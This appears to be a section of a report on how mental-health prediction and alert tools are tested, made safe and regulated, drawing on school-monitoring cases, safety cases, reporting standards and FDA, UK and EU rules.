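The consequences of alerts vary more than their accuracy. Lurye reports that nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years in Polk County, Florida, led to 72 involuntary hospitalisations, or about one for every seven alerts. A hospitalisation doesn't prove that the alert was right. In Tennessee, police arrested a 13-year-old girl over an offensive joke that the software had flagged as a threat. Her mother says the girl was strip-searched and spent the night in a cell.

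In December 2024, Ellen Barry described two cases involving alerts about self-harm in *The New York Times*. In Neosho, Missouri, a 16-year-old messaged a friend at night that she planned to take an overdose. Software alerted a school counsellor, who contacted the police. The girl had already taken pills when an officer and her mother reached her, and they got her to hospital. In Connecticut, three officers came to a family's home around midnight to question a 17-year-old about words from a poem she had written years earlier. Her parents said the visit left her badly shaken.

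The Missouri case is good evidence that an alert can bring help in time, and the Connecticut case is good evidence that a false alert can do harm, but neither shows how often this happens. A district could find out by recording what each alert led to and whether the student needed help, and by checking how many students who later came to serious harm had never been flagged. It could also make false alerts less harmful without changing the software, by having a counsellor phone the parents first whenever there is time.

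## Methods proposed for evaluating and assuring these systems

The failures described so far happened at different stages, so no single test would have caught them all. Garmin's stress score barely tracked how stressed people felt, depression models failed on data from a new year, and the smoking detector used by Vinci and colleagues did well in field studies but almost never went off in a new app. Developers can check for each kind of failure in turn, starting with tests that need few resources and put nobody at risk.

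### An order of tests

| Test | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Compare the measurement with a trusted one | The sensor measures something other than what the developers think | Whether the measurement predicts anything useful |
| 2. Test the finished model on new people and later periods | The model only works for familiar people or one year's habits | Whether it works inside the live system |
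| 3. Run it silently in the real service | Lost data, late scores, wrong settings, too many alarms to handle | Whether acting on the alarms helps |
| 4. Randomise the trigger | The help works just as well at any other time | Whether short-term gains last |
| 5. Run a trial on health outcomes | The whole package makes no worthwhile difference, or often does harm | Rare harms, and changes after the trial |
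| 6. Monitor the tool in use | Large new faults and large drops in accuracy | Harms that nobody notices or reports |

The first test is easiest to interpret when the trusted measurement is close to what the sensor records. Huckvale, Venkatesh and Christensen (2019), in *Toward clinical digital phenotyping*, note that phones overestimate how long people sleep and underestimate how disturbed their sleep is, compared with a wrist-worn movement monitor. A team that checked its sleep measure first would find this error directly, whereas one that went straight to predicting depression would see only a weak result with many possible causes.

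The trusted measurement can be wrong too. One model's measured errors in diagnosing eye disease fell by 30%, with no change to the model, when three specialists settled the correct answers by discussion instead of by majority vote.

In the third test, the tool runs in the live service with real patients, but nobody sees or acts on its output. This test would have revealed the wrong sensor settings in the smoking trial within days. It is also the last good chance to measure the tool's accuracy before staff's responses to its output start to change patients' outcomes.

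A silent run has to last long enough to include enough events. If 200 patients have an average of one episode a year, they will have about 100 episodes in six months. If the tool warns of 70 of them in time, its true sensitivity is probably between 60% and 79%. A clinic with 20 patients would need five years for the same precision.

Hiding a model's predictions from staff during a test run is hard to defend when the model predicts suicide, because the team may later find that it had a warning and did nothing. The team can agree beforehand to show staff the few most extreme scores, and accept that it can't measure the model's accuracy for those patients.

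Developers don't always need all six tests. A breathing prompt that is harmless when unneeded can go to a randomised test early. A tool can also pass a late test after failing an early one. For example, if the Korean circadian-rhythm app works only because of its daily advice about light, its developers could drop the forecasts.

### Showing that the target behaviour matters

All of these tests assume that the tool encourages something worth doing. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* sets out a framework for checking this before building a just-in-time intervention.

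The first step is to study how each person changes over time, because comparisons between people can be misleading. For example, physically active people have lower blood pressure than inactive people, but a person's blood pressure rises during exercise. Designers need to know about these changes within a person because their tool acts on one person at a particular moment.

The next step is to find out whether the change in activity or the change in mood comes first. People feel better after being active, but they are also more active when they already feel better. Even a clear order in time doesn't prove cause, since a free afternoon could lead to both a walk and a good mood. Proving cause takes an experiment, and researchers can't force people to go for a walk on randomly chosen days.

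They can randomise encouragement instead. In a within-person encouragement design, the phone suggests the behaviour at random times, and the researchers record whether the person does it and how they feel afterwards. They then calculate:

Effect of the behaviour = difference in outcome with and without encouragement / difference in how often people do the behaviour with and without encouragement

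Suppose people walk on 50% of the days when the phone suggests it and on 20% of other days, and their mood is 0.15 points higher on the days with a suggestion. The suggestion increased walking by 30 percentage points, so a walk improves mood by 0.15 / 0.30, or 0.5 points. Comparing days with and without a walk would be misleading if people tend to walk when they already feel well.

The calculation depends on the message affecting mood only by getting people to walk. If a friendly message adds 0.06 points by itself, the true effect of walking is only 0.09 / 0.30, or 0.3 points. The estimate is also imprecise unless the message substantially increases walking. If it raises walking only from 20% to 25% of days, the researchers have to divide by 0.05, which multiplies any chance error in the mood difference by 20. The result applies only to occasions when a message can get people to walk, which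 may exclude the days when they feel worst.

Ebner-Priemer and colleagues report that researchers have used this design to show that breaks from sitting affect how people feel in daily life. Once the cause is clear, they recommend factorial experiments to choose the type, length and frequency of the activity. Four components that can each be on or off give 16 combinations. With 160 participants, only ten people get each combination, but researchers can still compare the 80 people who get a given component with the 80 who don't. Testing a selected half of the combinations is cheaper, but researchers must assume that some components don't affect how others work. The last steps are a micro-randomised trial and then an ordinary randomised trial.

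The framework is slow, but it would keep teams from spending years on the timing of an ineffective exercise. It is less useful for relapse warnings, where the response is usually a call from a clinic or a change in medication. It also can't guarantee that people will keep using interventions that work. Ebner-Priemer and colleagues cite a review of 70 trials of smartphone interventions in which only 34% of users completed the programme.

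### What researchers should report

Other people can judge these tests only if researchers describe them properly. *Toward Participatory Precision Health With Co-Designed Recommendations* (Guan, Amara and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 just-in-time interventions for people aged 10 to 25. The studies had weaknesses throughout in how they reported participant selection, intervention delivery and the reliability of outcome measures. They also differed so much in outcomes and methods that the reviewers couldn't combine the results or formally grade the evidence.

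Three standards cover different parts of the problem:

- TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers that develop or test a prediction model. It asks where the data came from, how the researchers defined the outcome, how they handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration and its performance in different groups.
- PROBAST+AI (2025) helps readers judge such a model. It asks whether the participants, predictors, outcome and analysis could have produced a misleading result, and whether the study applies to the reader's own patients. Data leakage would count against a study here.
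- DECIDE-AI (2022) covers the first small studies in which clinicians use an AI system with real patients. It asks who used the system, how it fitted into their work, how often they followed its advice, what errors occurred, and whether the developers changed it during the study.

None of the three reporting guidelines sets a standard that a system must meet, so a paper can follow TRIPOD+AI perfectly and still describe a useless model. Researchers in this field probably neglect DECIDE-AI the most, although reporting the items it lists would have made the failed relapse trials easier to interpret.

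Trials also often fail to report harm. In a 2024 review of mental-health app trials, Linardon and colleagues found that only 55 of 171 (32%) reported any information about adverse events. In the 13 app groups with usable figures, 6.7% of participants got worse, and people in control groups were no less likely to. This is mildly reassuring about the apps in those trials, but it is little evidence about the apps in the two thirds of trials that reported nothing on adverse events.

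Researchers running a trial will find few harms if they wait for participants to complain. They should ask everyone in both groups the same questions at set times, including whether a wrong alert frightened them, whether staff changed their treatment because of one, and whether they put off asking for help because the app had given no alert.

### Looking for hazards before anyone is harmed

Trials are a poor way to discover rare failures, so engineers in aviation and other dangerous industries try to identify them in advance. *Preliminary Safety Analysis of a Wearable Clinic for the Early Detection* (Habli, Stockton-Powdrell and colleagues, 2020) applied this approach to a phone-based system for detecting psychotic relapse early in people with schizophrenia and other serious mental illness.

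Clinicians, engineers, data scientists, economists and members of the public first mapped how information would move through the system. For each step, they then asked what would happen if the information went wrong in one of five ways. Applied to the message that tells the care team about a high risk of relapse, the five guide words lead to questions like these:

- **Omission:** what if the message never arrives?
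- **Commission:** what if it arrives when the risk is low?
- **Early:** what if it arrives before there is anything for staff to find?
- **Late:** what if it arrives after the patient is already in hospital?
- **Value:** what if it names the wrong patient or the wrong level of risk?

One cause of omission was an ordinary phone setting that turns off all notifications. The patient would stop seeing the app's questions, the model would stop receiving data, and no warning would follow. The team proposed training users and giving the app more control over phone settings. Training seems a weak safeguard for people who may be becoming psychotic. Alerting the clinic when answers stop arriving would be a stronger one.

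The value of this method depends on who takes part. The NHS's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) warns that engineers and safety staff are unlikely to identify the right hazards by themselves, and recommends involving health professionals from the start. Patients, who know when they take the watch off, would be just as useful.

Published examples from mental health seem to be rare, and most do not cover systems in real use. The Wearable Clinic analysis covers an early design. The Alan Turing Institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* describes a way to justify ethical claims about such tools. The institute has prepared four case studies of hypothetical projects for it, including a peer-support platform whose algorithm alerts professionals to users at risk. A University of York thesis by Aftab lists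 ways clinical chatbots can fail and shows how to turn the list into safety requirements.

### From hazards to a safety case

A list of hazards doesn't show that a system is safe, so a safety case adds an argument that the system's makers have dealt with each hazard well enough, with evidence for every step. *Safety cases for digital health innovations* (Sujan and Habli, 2021) compares a safety case to the discussion section of a research paper, which explains what the results do and don't support.

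The best-known method for machine learning comes from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. **Scope.** Decide what the model must do for the whole system to be safe, given what people and other parts of the system will do.
2. **Requirements.** Turn this into something measurable. "Warn the clinic in time" might become "warn at least three days before 60% of episodes" (performance) and "still do so when a tenth of the data is missing" (robustness).
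3. **Data.** Show that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model for kidney failure whose training data were 93.6% male.
4. **Learning.** Train the model and explain the choices made.
5. **Verification.** Test it against the requirements on separate data.
6. **Deployment.** Connect it to the rest of the system, test realistic scenarios, and plan a response to the errors that remain.

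Teams return to earlier stages when a later one reveals a problem. The second stage is probably the most useful for health apps, because it stops developers from using overall accuracy as a measure of safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that a car that reads a 40 mph sign as 30 makes a much less dangerous mistake than one that reads it as 70. Similarly, a relapse model that warns a week too early is safer than one that warns a day too late, though each may count as one error.

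AMLAS covers only the model and assumes that somebody else has set the right safety requirements for the whole service. A team could therefore complete all six stages for a model that predicts relapse even if the clinic using it has nobody on duty at weekends. AMLAS also focuses on models that finish learning before release, and gives less guidance on algorithms that keep learning, such as those in Oralytics and MiWaves.

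England's National Health Service (NHS) has a broader process, with one standard for manufacturers (DCB0129) and another for the organisations that use their products (DCB0160). A manufacturer can reuse its safety case for every customer, but each hospital or clinic has to assess the risks of its own use. This division is sensible because the same alert is much safer where a crisis team works all night.

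The standards weren't written for machine learning. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022) write in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems* that medical regulation also assumed software that follows fixed rules. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* acknowledges that the current versions don't adequately address AI. Participants in the review's focus groups also wanted stronger monitoring after release. NHS England consulted on changes until 11 September 2026.

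### A safety argument for a relapse-warning app

Suppose a clinic wants to use an app that predicts episodes of bipolar disorder using data from a watch and a phone. The clinic has 200 patients, who average one episode a year each. When the app raises an alarm, a nurse phones the patient. The clinic might claim that, for adults who agree to wear the watch, adding the app to their usual care is acceptably safe as long as a nurse is on duty every day.

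The numbers in this example are invented, and a real clinic would have to choose its own. Habli and colleagues found that neither safety standards nor clinical guidelines specify an acceptable level of risk for such a tool.

| | Missed episode | False alarm | Silent sensor loss | Model gone stale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cause** | The episode doesn't change sleep or movement in the usual way | A holiday, a cold or a new job changes the patient's habits | The watch is off, or a phone update blocks the app | The watch maker changes how it counts steps, or new patients differ from earlier ones |
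| **Consequence** | Nobody acts, and the patient may have felt safe to wait | Worry, wasted calls, perhaps needless medication | The clinic mistakes missing data for good health | More missed episodes or false alarms, with no visible fault |
| **Control** | Keep all routine appointments; never tell a patient that they are well | A nurse phones first; nobody changes treatment because of an alarm alone | Show "not monitored" to patient and clinic after 24 hours | Keep the model fixed, log updates to devices, compare new data with the training data |
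| **Evidence** | In a silent run, 70 of 100 episodes had a timely warning | The same run produced about nine alarms a week, and the nurse has time for 15 | Testers caused 60 sensor failures, and the app reported them all | The model passed a test on a later year and at another clinic |
| **Signal to withdraw the claim** | 24 or more missed episodes in three months | More than 15 alarms a week for three weeks, or any treatment changed because of an alarm alone | Any patient unmonitored for three days without a notice | Data outside the range covered by the tests, until a new test is complete |

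If the signal for missed episodes is a recorded sensitivity below 60%, withdrawing the claim on that signal could shut down an app that works, because episodes the nurse prevents do not appear in the records. For example, of 100 coming episodes, the app warns of 70 and misses 30. If the nurse prevents half of the 70, the records contain only the other 35 and the 30 missed ones. The recorded sensitivity is then 35 out of 65, or 54%.

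Counting missed episodes avoids this problem, because no warning has affected them. The clinic expects about 60 a year, or 15 every three months. If the true rate has not changed, the clinic would see 24 or more in about 2% of three-month periods. If the rate doubled, it would see that many in almost 90% of them. But the count is reliable only if staff regularly interview every patient, because a clinic that interviewed only those with an alarm would find very few missed episodes.

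The false alarms look manageable. If the app checks once a week with 97% specificity, it will raise about 306 false alarms and 140 correct ones a year, so the nurse will find a patient who is becoming ill in just under a third of calls.

Missing data could create more work for the clinic than the alarms do. If each patient left the watch off for two days once a month, the clinic would get about 46 notices a week, five times the number of alarms. The clinic could have the app text patients first and ask the nurse to phone only those who don't reply. The evidence is also weakest for missing data, because even after 60 successful tests the app could miss up to about 5% of sensor failures, and testers can only cause the failures they have thought of.

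An outdated model is the hardest of the four problems to detect, because the app continues to produce plausible scores. The NHS supplement recommends making data drift an explicit safety requirement. It also recommends that the manufacturer and the health service agree on who will monitor for drift, since the manufacturer has the data while the clinic sees the patients. Retraining the model on the clinic's own records would bring back the problem that treatment prompted by a prediction can prevent the predicted outcome, which makes a correct prediction look wrong in the records.

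If any signal appears, the clinic should stop relying on the app, tell patients that monitoring has ended, and return to its previous schedule of appointments. That fallback fails if the clinic has cut those appointments, for instance to pay for the app.

### Whether human review, abstention and override work

The safety argument for the relapse app relies heavily on the nurse. Human review can remove false alarms, as it did with Gaggle's school alerts. But it can't catch cases the software never flagged, and reviewers also dismiss some correct alarms. If the nurse dismissed one in ten correct alarms, the share of episodes caught would fall from 70% to 63%.

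Reviewers may also trust the software too much, which researchers call automation bias. In an experiment published in 2023, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 46% of the time when it was wrong. Less experienced radiologists did much worse when it was wrong. A reviewer who reads a risk score and a short summary is in a similar position. A nurse who talks to the patient is a better safeguard than a second person looking at the same screen, because the nurse has independent information. Review also fails when nobody follows through, as often happened with the suicide alerts at Vanderbilt.

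Abstention means that the model gives no answer when it is uncertain. The best evidence for it here comes from PULSE, whose high-confidence predictions were much more accurate but rare. Frequent abstention does little harm in a stress app, but in a relapse app each abstention leaves a patient unmonitored unless a person takes over. The model's confidence can also be wrong for patients unlike those it was trained on, so developers should test whether it abstains more often on such data.

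Override lets a user or clinician reject what the tool does. It worked as a safeguard when Tandem told pump users to turn off faulty automation. Sujan and Habli suggest auditing the logs of hospital infusion pumps to see whether staff override them more often than expected, which could reveal a problem. In mental health, the person who can override the tool may be the one becoming ill. For example, someone with emerging mania might turn off the app because they feel wonderful. The clinic and the patient can agree, while the patient is well, on what staff should do if that happens.

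Researchers don't seem to have tested whether adding any of these safeguards to a mental-health tool reduces harm. A trial could test this fairly easily by randomly assigning alarms to be acted on immediately or reviewed first, at least where a short delay is safe.

### Whether a safety case becomes paperwork

The main objection to safety cases is that people write them to satisfy a rule and then ignore them. The usual example is the Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft lost in Afghanistan in 2006. It had a safety case, but an independent review found a box-ticking culture and serious weaknesses in how the organisations involved used safety cases.

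There is also no conclusive evidence that safety cases improve safety. Sujan and Habli attribute this partly to the rarity of disasters, which makes any effect hard to measure, and partly to how much the practice varies. The FDA has recommended safety cases for infusion pumps since 2010, but when Sujan and Habli wrote in 2021, nobody had evaluated the effect on adverse events.

The best study from healthcare supports both sides. *What can Safety Cases offer for patient safety?* (Liberati, Martin and colleagues, 2023) followed nine NHS hospital sites whose staff wrote safety cases for parts of their care, such as prescribing. The researchers did 143 interviews and read 13 of the safety cases, which had a median length of 43 pages, though one was 360. Staff found hazards they had previously overlooked, with a median of 22 per case. But many came from staffing, budgets or other departments,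 and the people who found them couldn't fix them. Some teams used the document to ask managers for help instead of to show that care was safe. Managers then had to choose between addressing a possible harm and fixing a problem that had already hurt someone.

Sujan and Habli reply that safety cases can still be useful for improvement, at least until health services have the skills and agreed risk limits to use them for regulation. Finding 22 hazards is useful even if the final argument is weak. They add that few clinical safety cases are public, which makes it hard to learn from them or challenge them. Publishing them would help, and so would fixing in advance the numbers at which a safety claim must be withdrawn. A clinic's promise to stop after 24 missed episodes is easier for outsiders to check than a statement that it "monitors performance".

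If safety cases were optional, most organisations would probably skip them, since many do so even when they are compulsory. For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (2025), Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to every NHS trust and regional health board in England about their digital tools of all kinds. Among tools with usable data, 17% had safety documents under both standards and 70% had none. Tools without these documents may still be safe, but nobody has demonstrated their safety.

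Lack of time is one reason. BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* (2026) reports that NHS trusts have an average of 1.3 full-time clinical safety officers, who usually have other duties. The average trust in the earlier survey had 107 digital tools, so each full-time officer has about 82 to cover and less than three working days a year for each.

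## What regulators require

Few of the safeguards described so far are required for every tool. In the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, a maker's duties depend mainly on whether its product has a medical purpose. Software is usually a medical device if it is meant to diagnose, treat or prevent an illness, but usually not if it is meant only to support a healthy lifestyle, even if it runs the same model on the same data.

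### The medical-purpose test

Whether a product is clearly a medical device can depend on what it is sold to do, even when the sensor, model and error rate are the same. For example, a company might sell a watch that estimates stress from heart rate variability to help people manage everyday stress, and a high score might bring up a breathing exercise. That watch is not clearly a medical device. It clearly would be if another company sold it to detect the return of an anxiety disorder and a high score alerted the patient's clinic.

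US law excludes healthy-lifestyle software from the definition of a device if it is unrelated to disease (Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products*, 2026). In January 2026, the FDA revised its wellness guidance to let more wearable measurements, including heart rate variability, count as wellness features (McGuireWoods' *Signaling More Flexibility, FDA Says More Wearable Devices Qualify*). These features must avoid clinical claims, clinical thresholds and prompts for medical management (ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices*). Examples of wellness claims include claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" (quoted in Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance*, 2026).

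FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing paper, explains that a product's design and distribution can also reveal its intended use, so a disclaimer alone doesn't determine it. A company that called its app "wellness" but built it to send relapse alerts to psychiatric clinics would therefore have a weak case for relying on that label.

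The FDA also has a middle category of products that may be devices but pose so little risk that it chooses not to enforce the rules. The briefing paper's example is an app that offers a "skill of the day" to people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition, which they can open when they feel more anxious. The example doesn't cover whether the FDA would make the same choice for a just-in-time version, which predicts when the person is anxious. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* notes that the 2026 guidance doesn't specifically address AI products.

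Regulators consider a product's intended purpose before its accuracy, so a stress score that barely tracks how stressed people feel can stay on sale as a wellness feature. Device law can also miss tools whose errors have serious consequences. It probably doesn't cover school monitoring software, which companies sell for safety rather than treatment, even when the software's alerts bring police to a student's home.

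### What the FDA's advisers recommended

On 6 November 2025, the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee about a hypothetical chatbot, based on a large language model, that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression who weren't in therapy. The committee's advice, which doesn't bind the agency, appears in FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) and, at greater length, in FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

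- **Evidence before sale.** Trials should compare the product with something better than a waiting list, exclude as few patients as possible, and measure how well people function as well as their symptoms. They should report how often the product misses a safety problem. Testing should begin under a clinician's supervision.
- **Monitoring after sale.** Makers should watch for falling accuracy, overuse and gradual expansion into uses that nobody tested. Patients and clinicians need a clear way to report harm.
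- **Labelling.** Users should know that they are talking to software, what it is for, who can prescribe it, how it uses their data and where to turn in a crisis.
- **Escalation to people.** A clinician should assess each patient first and agree a plan in case symptoms get worse. The committee also discussed a single-tap button for reaching further support, including emergency services.

This advice is sensible, but it emphasizes missed cases, and trials should report false alarms too. A chatbot that treated every user as suicidal would miss no cases. The button works only for people who are able and willing to press it.

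The committee became more cautious as the hypothetical product became more independent. Members would consider sale without a prescription only for mild depression that a clinician had already diagnosed. They thought it much riskier to let the software diagnose people itself, because current systems can't reliably rule out other illnesses or detect suicidal intent. They considered a product that diagnosed and treated several conditions the riskiest, and were very uncomfortable with any unsupervised use by people aged 21 or under.

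In one presentation, Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth reported that Therabot, a chatbot his team built, had greatly improved symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders in a randomised trial. But staff monitored all its messages in near real time and stepped in when necessary, so the trial can't show how safe Therabot would be without that supervision.

In August 2026, the FDA published a nonbinding discussion paper on generative AI in all kinds of medical devices (FDA, 2026). It asked for views on risk assessment, evidence before sale and monitoring afterwards. Reuter (2026) reports in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* that the agency had received hundreds of comments by early November.

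By the time of the committee's meeting, the FDA had authorised more than 1,200 AI devices, none of which used generative AI for a mental-health condition. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app company's website, counts 1,614 devices on the agency's list in September 2026 and still none of that kind. Most mental-health apps reach the public as wellness products without any review, so their absence from the list doesn't mean that the FDA has rejected them.

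### Rules for planned updates

Device law is traditionally based on the assumption that the product on sale is the one the regulator reviewed, which is awkward for a model that needs retraining. The FDA addresses this with the predetermined change control plan, in which the manufacturer describes future changes as part of its original application. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

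A plan for a relapse-warning app might allow yearly retraining on new patients' data. The maker would test each version at a clinic that supplied no training data, and release it only if it still gave timely warning of at least 60% of episodes and raised no more false alarms than before. Offering the app to teenagers would fall outside the plan. The FDA says that selling a prescription device over the counter would also probably need a new application, because patients need different instructions than clinicians do.

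If the software updates itself, as the Oralytics algorithm did every week, the FDA would look at the limits on those updates, how the maker tracks performance, and whether users are told about changes. The maker's plan for updates would also need test data that the tool's warnings haven't affected.

Products built on another company's language model are harder to fit into this scheme, because the maker can't describe changes that its supplier hasn't announced. The maker could pay to keep using a fixed version of the model for as long as the supplier offers it, or repeat its safety tests before every switch to a new version.

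Speakers at the FDA meeting disagreed about who should test these systems. Jacobson wanted developers to test their own systems continually while the FDA audited the process. Two speakers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wanted makers to give independent researchers access to simulate crises themselves. Outside testing seems worthwhile, because the Youth AI Safety Institute found missing parental alerts that weren't apparent from OpenAI's own figures.

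### State laws on AI therapy

Several American states have passed laws on AI in mental-health care without waiting for the FDA. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, in force since August 2025, forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it. It also bars therapists from using AI to detect clients' emotions or mental states, which could rule out many tools in this field, however accurate they are. Nevada prohibits companies from claiming that an AI system can provide mental-health care. Utah requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and restricts what their makers do with users' data.

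New York and California, by contrast, in effect require detection. Their laws require companion chatbots, which many people use for emotional support, to have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. Such a procedure is of little use unless the software can recognise those thoughts. The laws set no standard for the detector's sensitivity.

### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices in the UK, and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) advises the NHS on which treatments are worth using. On 23 November 2026 they launched a regulatory sandbox for AI mental health tools, where companies work through problems with regulators before the rules are settled. MHRA's *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026) says the scheme will explore what evidence these tools need, how regulators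 can assess them, and which safeguards are proportionate. NICE will test new ways of evaluating them without affecting its live decisions.

The Airlock opened by inviting applications, so it has no findings yet. Medical Device Network reports that funding for the wider digital mental health programme runs until autumn 2028. The launch announcement cites research in which 37% of adults had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, and notes that only some of these chatbots may count as medical devices. A company content to sell an unregulated chatbot has little reason to apply.

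The Airlock builds on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, which reported in September 2026 after hearing from more than 12,000 people. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises its main proposals:

- New AI models would start with a provisional authorisation, like a learner driver's L-plates, and get a fuller one after proving themselves under close supervision.
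- Regulators would monitor AI devices throughout their working lives instead of relying on a single approval.
- The public could look up safety information about a device, including any incidents.
- The MHRA would have stronger enforcement powers.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that many makers place their own software in Class I, the lowest-risk class, which leaves regulators knowing little about the risks. The Commission wants a clearer definition of a medical device and a way to authorise planned changes in advance. MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026), which covers an earlier phase of the general AI Airlock, also calls for clear guidance on change control plans.

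The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026), but has so far set out only priorities and first steps. Provisional authorisation could suit relapse warnings well, since a supervised period in a few clinics would reveal lost data and excessive alarms before wider use, but those clinics would need staff to supervise it. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, which did research for the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has the capacity and skills to monitor AI. The shortage of clinical safety officers suggests that most of the NHS doesn't have them yet.

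### The European Union

The Medical Device Regulation is one of two EU laws that can apply to the same tool. It covers software with a medical purpose, and its definition of a medical device includes the "prediction" and "prognosis" of disease. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least Class IIa, so an independent body has to assess it before sale. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as it could with a suicide alert.

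The AI Act treats an AI medical device as "high-risk" if the medical device rules require an independent assessment of it. The maker then has additional duties on training data, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, but can combine the paperwork and have one body assess the product under both laws. A relapse-warning app would therefore probably be high-risk, while the device rules would not cover a stress app with no medical purpose.

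A health intervention that acts on predicted mental states might fall under the EU AI Act's separate rules for emotion recognition, meaning software that infers emotions or intentions from biometric data such as the face, voice or pulse. The Act bans such software at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 read the exception narrowly. A certified medical device used for therapy can qualify, but an employer's scanning of staff for burnout or depression does not.

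Elsewhere, emotion recognition is legal but high-risk, and people must be told when it is operating. So an app that inferred sadness from the pulse could face strict duties in Europe while counting as a wellness product in the United States. It is less clear whether stress counts as an emotion, because the Act doesn't list it among its examples and excludes physical states such as fatigue. Software that reads only what people type generally falls outside the definition of emotion recognition.

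| AI Act rule | Start date in the Act as adopted in 2024 | Latest date proposed by the Commission in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition at work and in education | 2 February 2025 | No change |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk duties for emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

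Developers should check the current text of the Act before relying on either high-risk date. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act's direct high-risk requirements, arguing that two sets of rules were too burdensome.

### Lighter or stricter rules

The argument for lighter rules is based on the shortage of care. Many people who turn to an app have no therapist, so delaying approval of a useful app also does harm. FDA commissioner Marty Makary said the agency must promote information-only tools and "just guard against major safety concerns" (quoted in Pharmaceutical Executive, 2026).

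Developers made more specific complaints at the FDA meeting. The head of Kintsugi, which screens for depression by voice, said long reviews and uncertain payment prevent promising tools from reaching patients. The head of CooperSoft described the cost of compliance for small companies. Thomas Hull of Slingshot AI, which makes a chatbot called Ash, argued that existing policy controls the risks of wellness products. All three have a commercial interest in lighter rules, but they may still be right about the costs. Jacobson, who works at a university, also warned against approving tools for only one diagnosis or only on prescription, since many patients have several conditions and already have unregulated alternatives on their phones.

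Supporters of stricter rules reply that people use wellness products as treatment regardless of how they are labelled. Diana Zuckerman of the National Center for Health Research told the committee that a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis, and that people who avoid therapy are unlikely to heed a warning to seek it. She wanted randomised trials before approval. Sneha Dave of Generation Patient, which represents young people with chronic illness, asked the FDA to regulate AI companions as medical devices. Michael Abrams of the campaign group Public Citizen wanted makers to deal with drifting accuracy before selling their products. He also feared that companies would use FDA authorisation to protect themselves from claims by people they had harmed.

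The British counsellors' association BACP wants products to be closely monitored after sale and opposes replacing human care with AI (*AI has a role to play in improving mental health*, 2026).

The argument for quick access is strong for tools that work, or that are cheap and nearly harmless when they don't. A breathing prompt may be in the second group, and requiring a large trial before anyone could sell one would achieve little. The argument is much weaker for relapse warnings, because most of the trials so far found no benefit, and getting an ineffective warning sooner doesn't help patients. It is weakest for tools that people rely on in a suicidal crisis, because a missed case could be fatal and the user may have stopped looking for other help.

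Regulators could account for these differences by considering what a tool does with its estimate as well as what its maker claims. The maker of a product that contacts a clinic, a parent or the police about someone's mental state would then have to report missed cases and false alarms, whether or not it marketed the product as medical. Wellness apps that only offer an exercise could stay lightly regulated, as long as they didn't present a doubtful stress score as fact.
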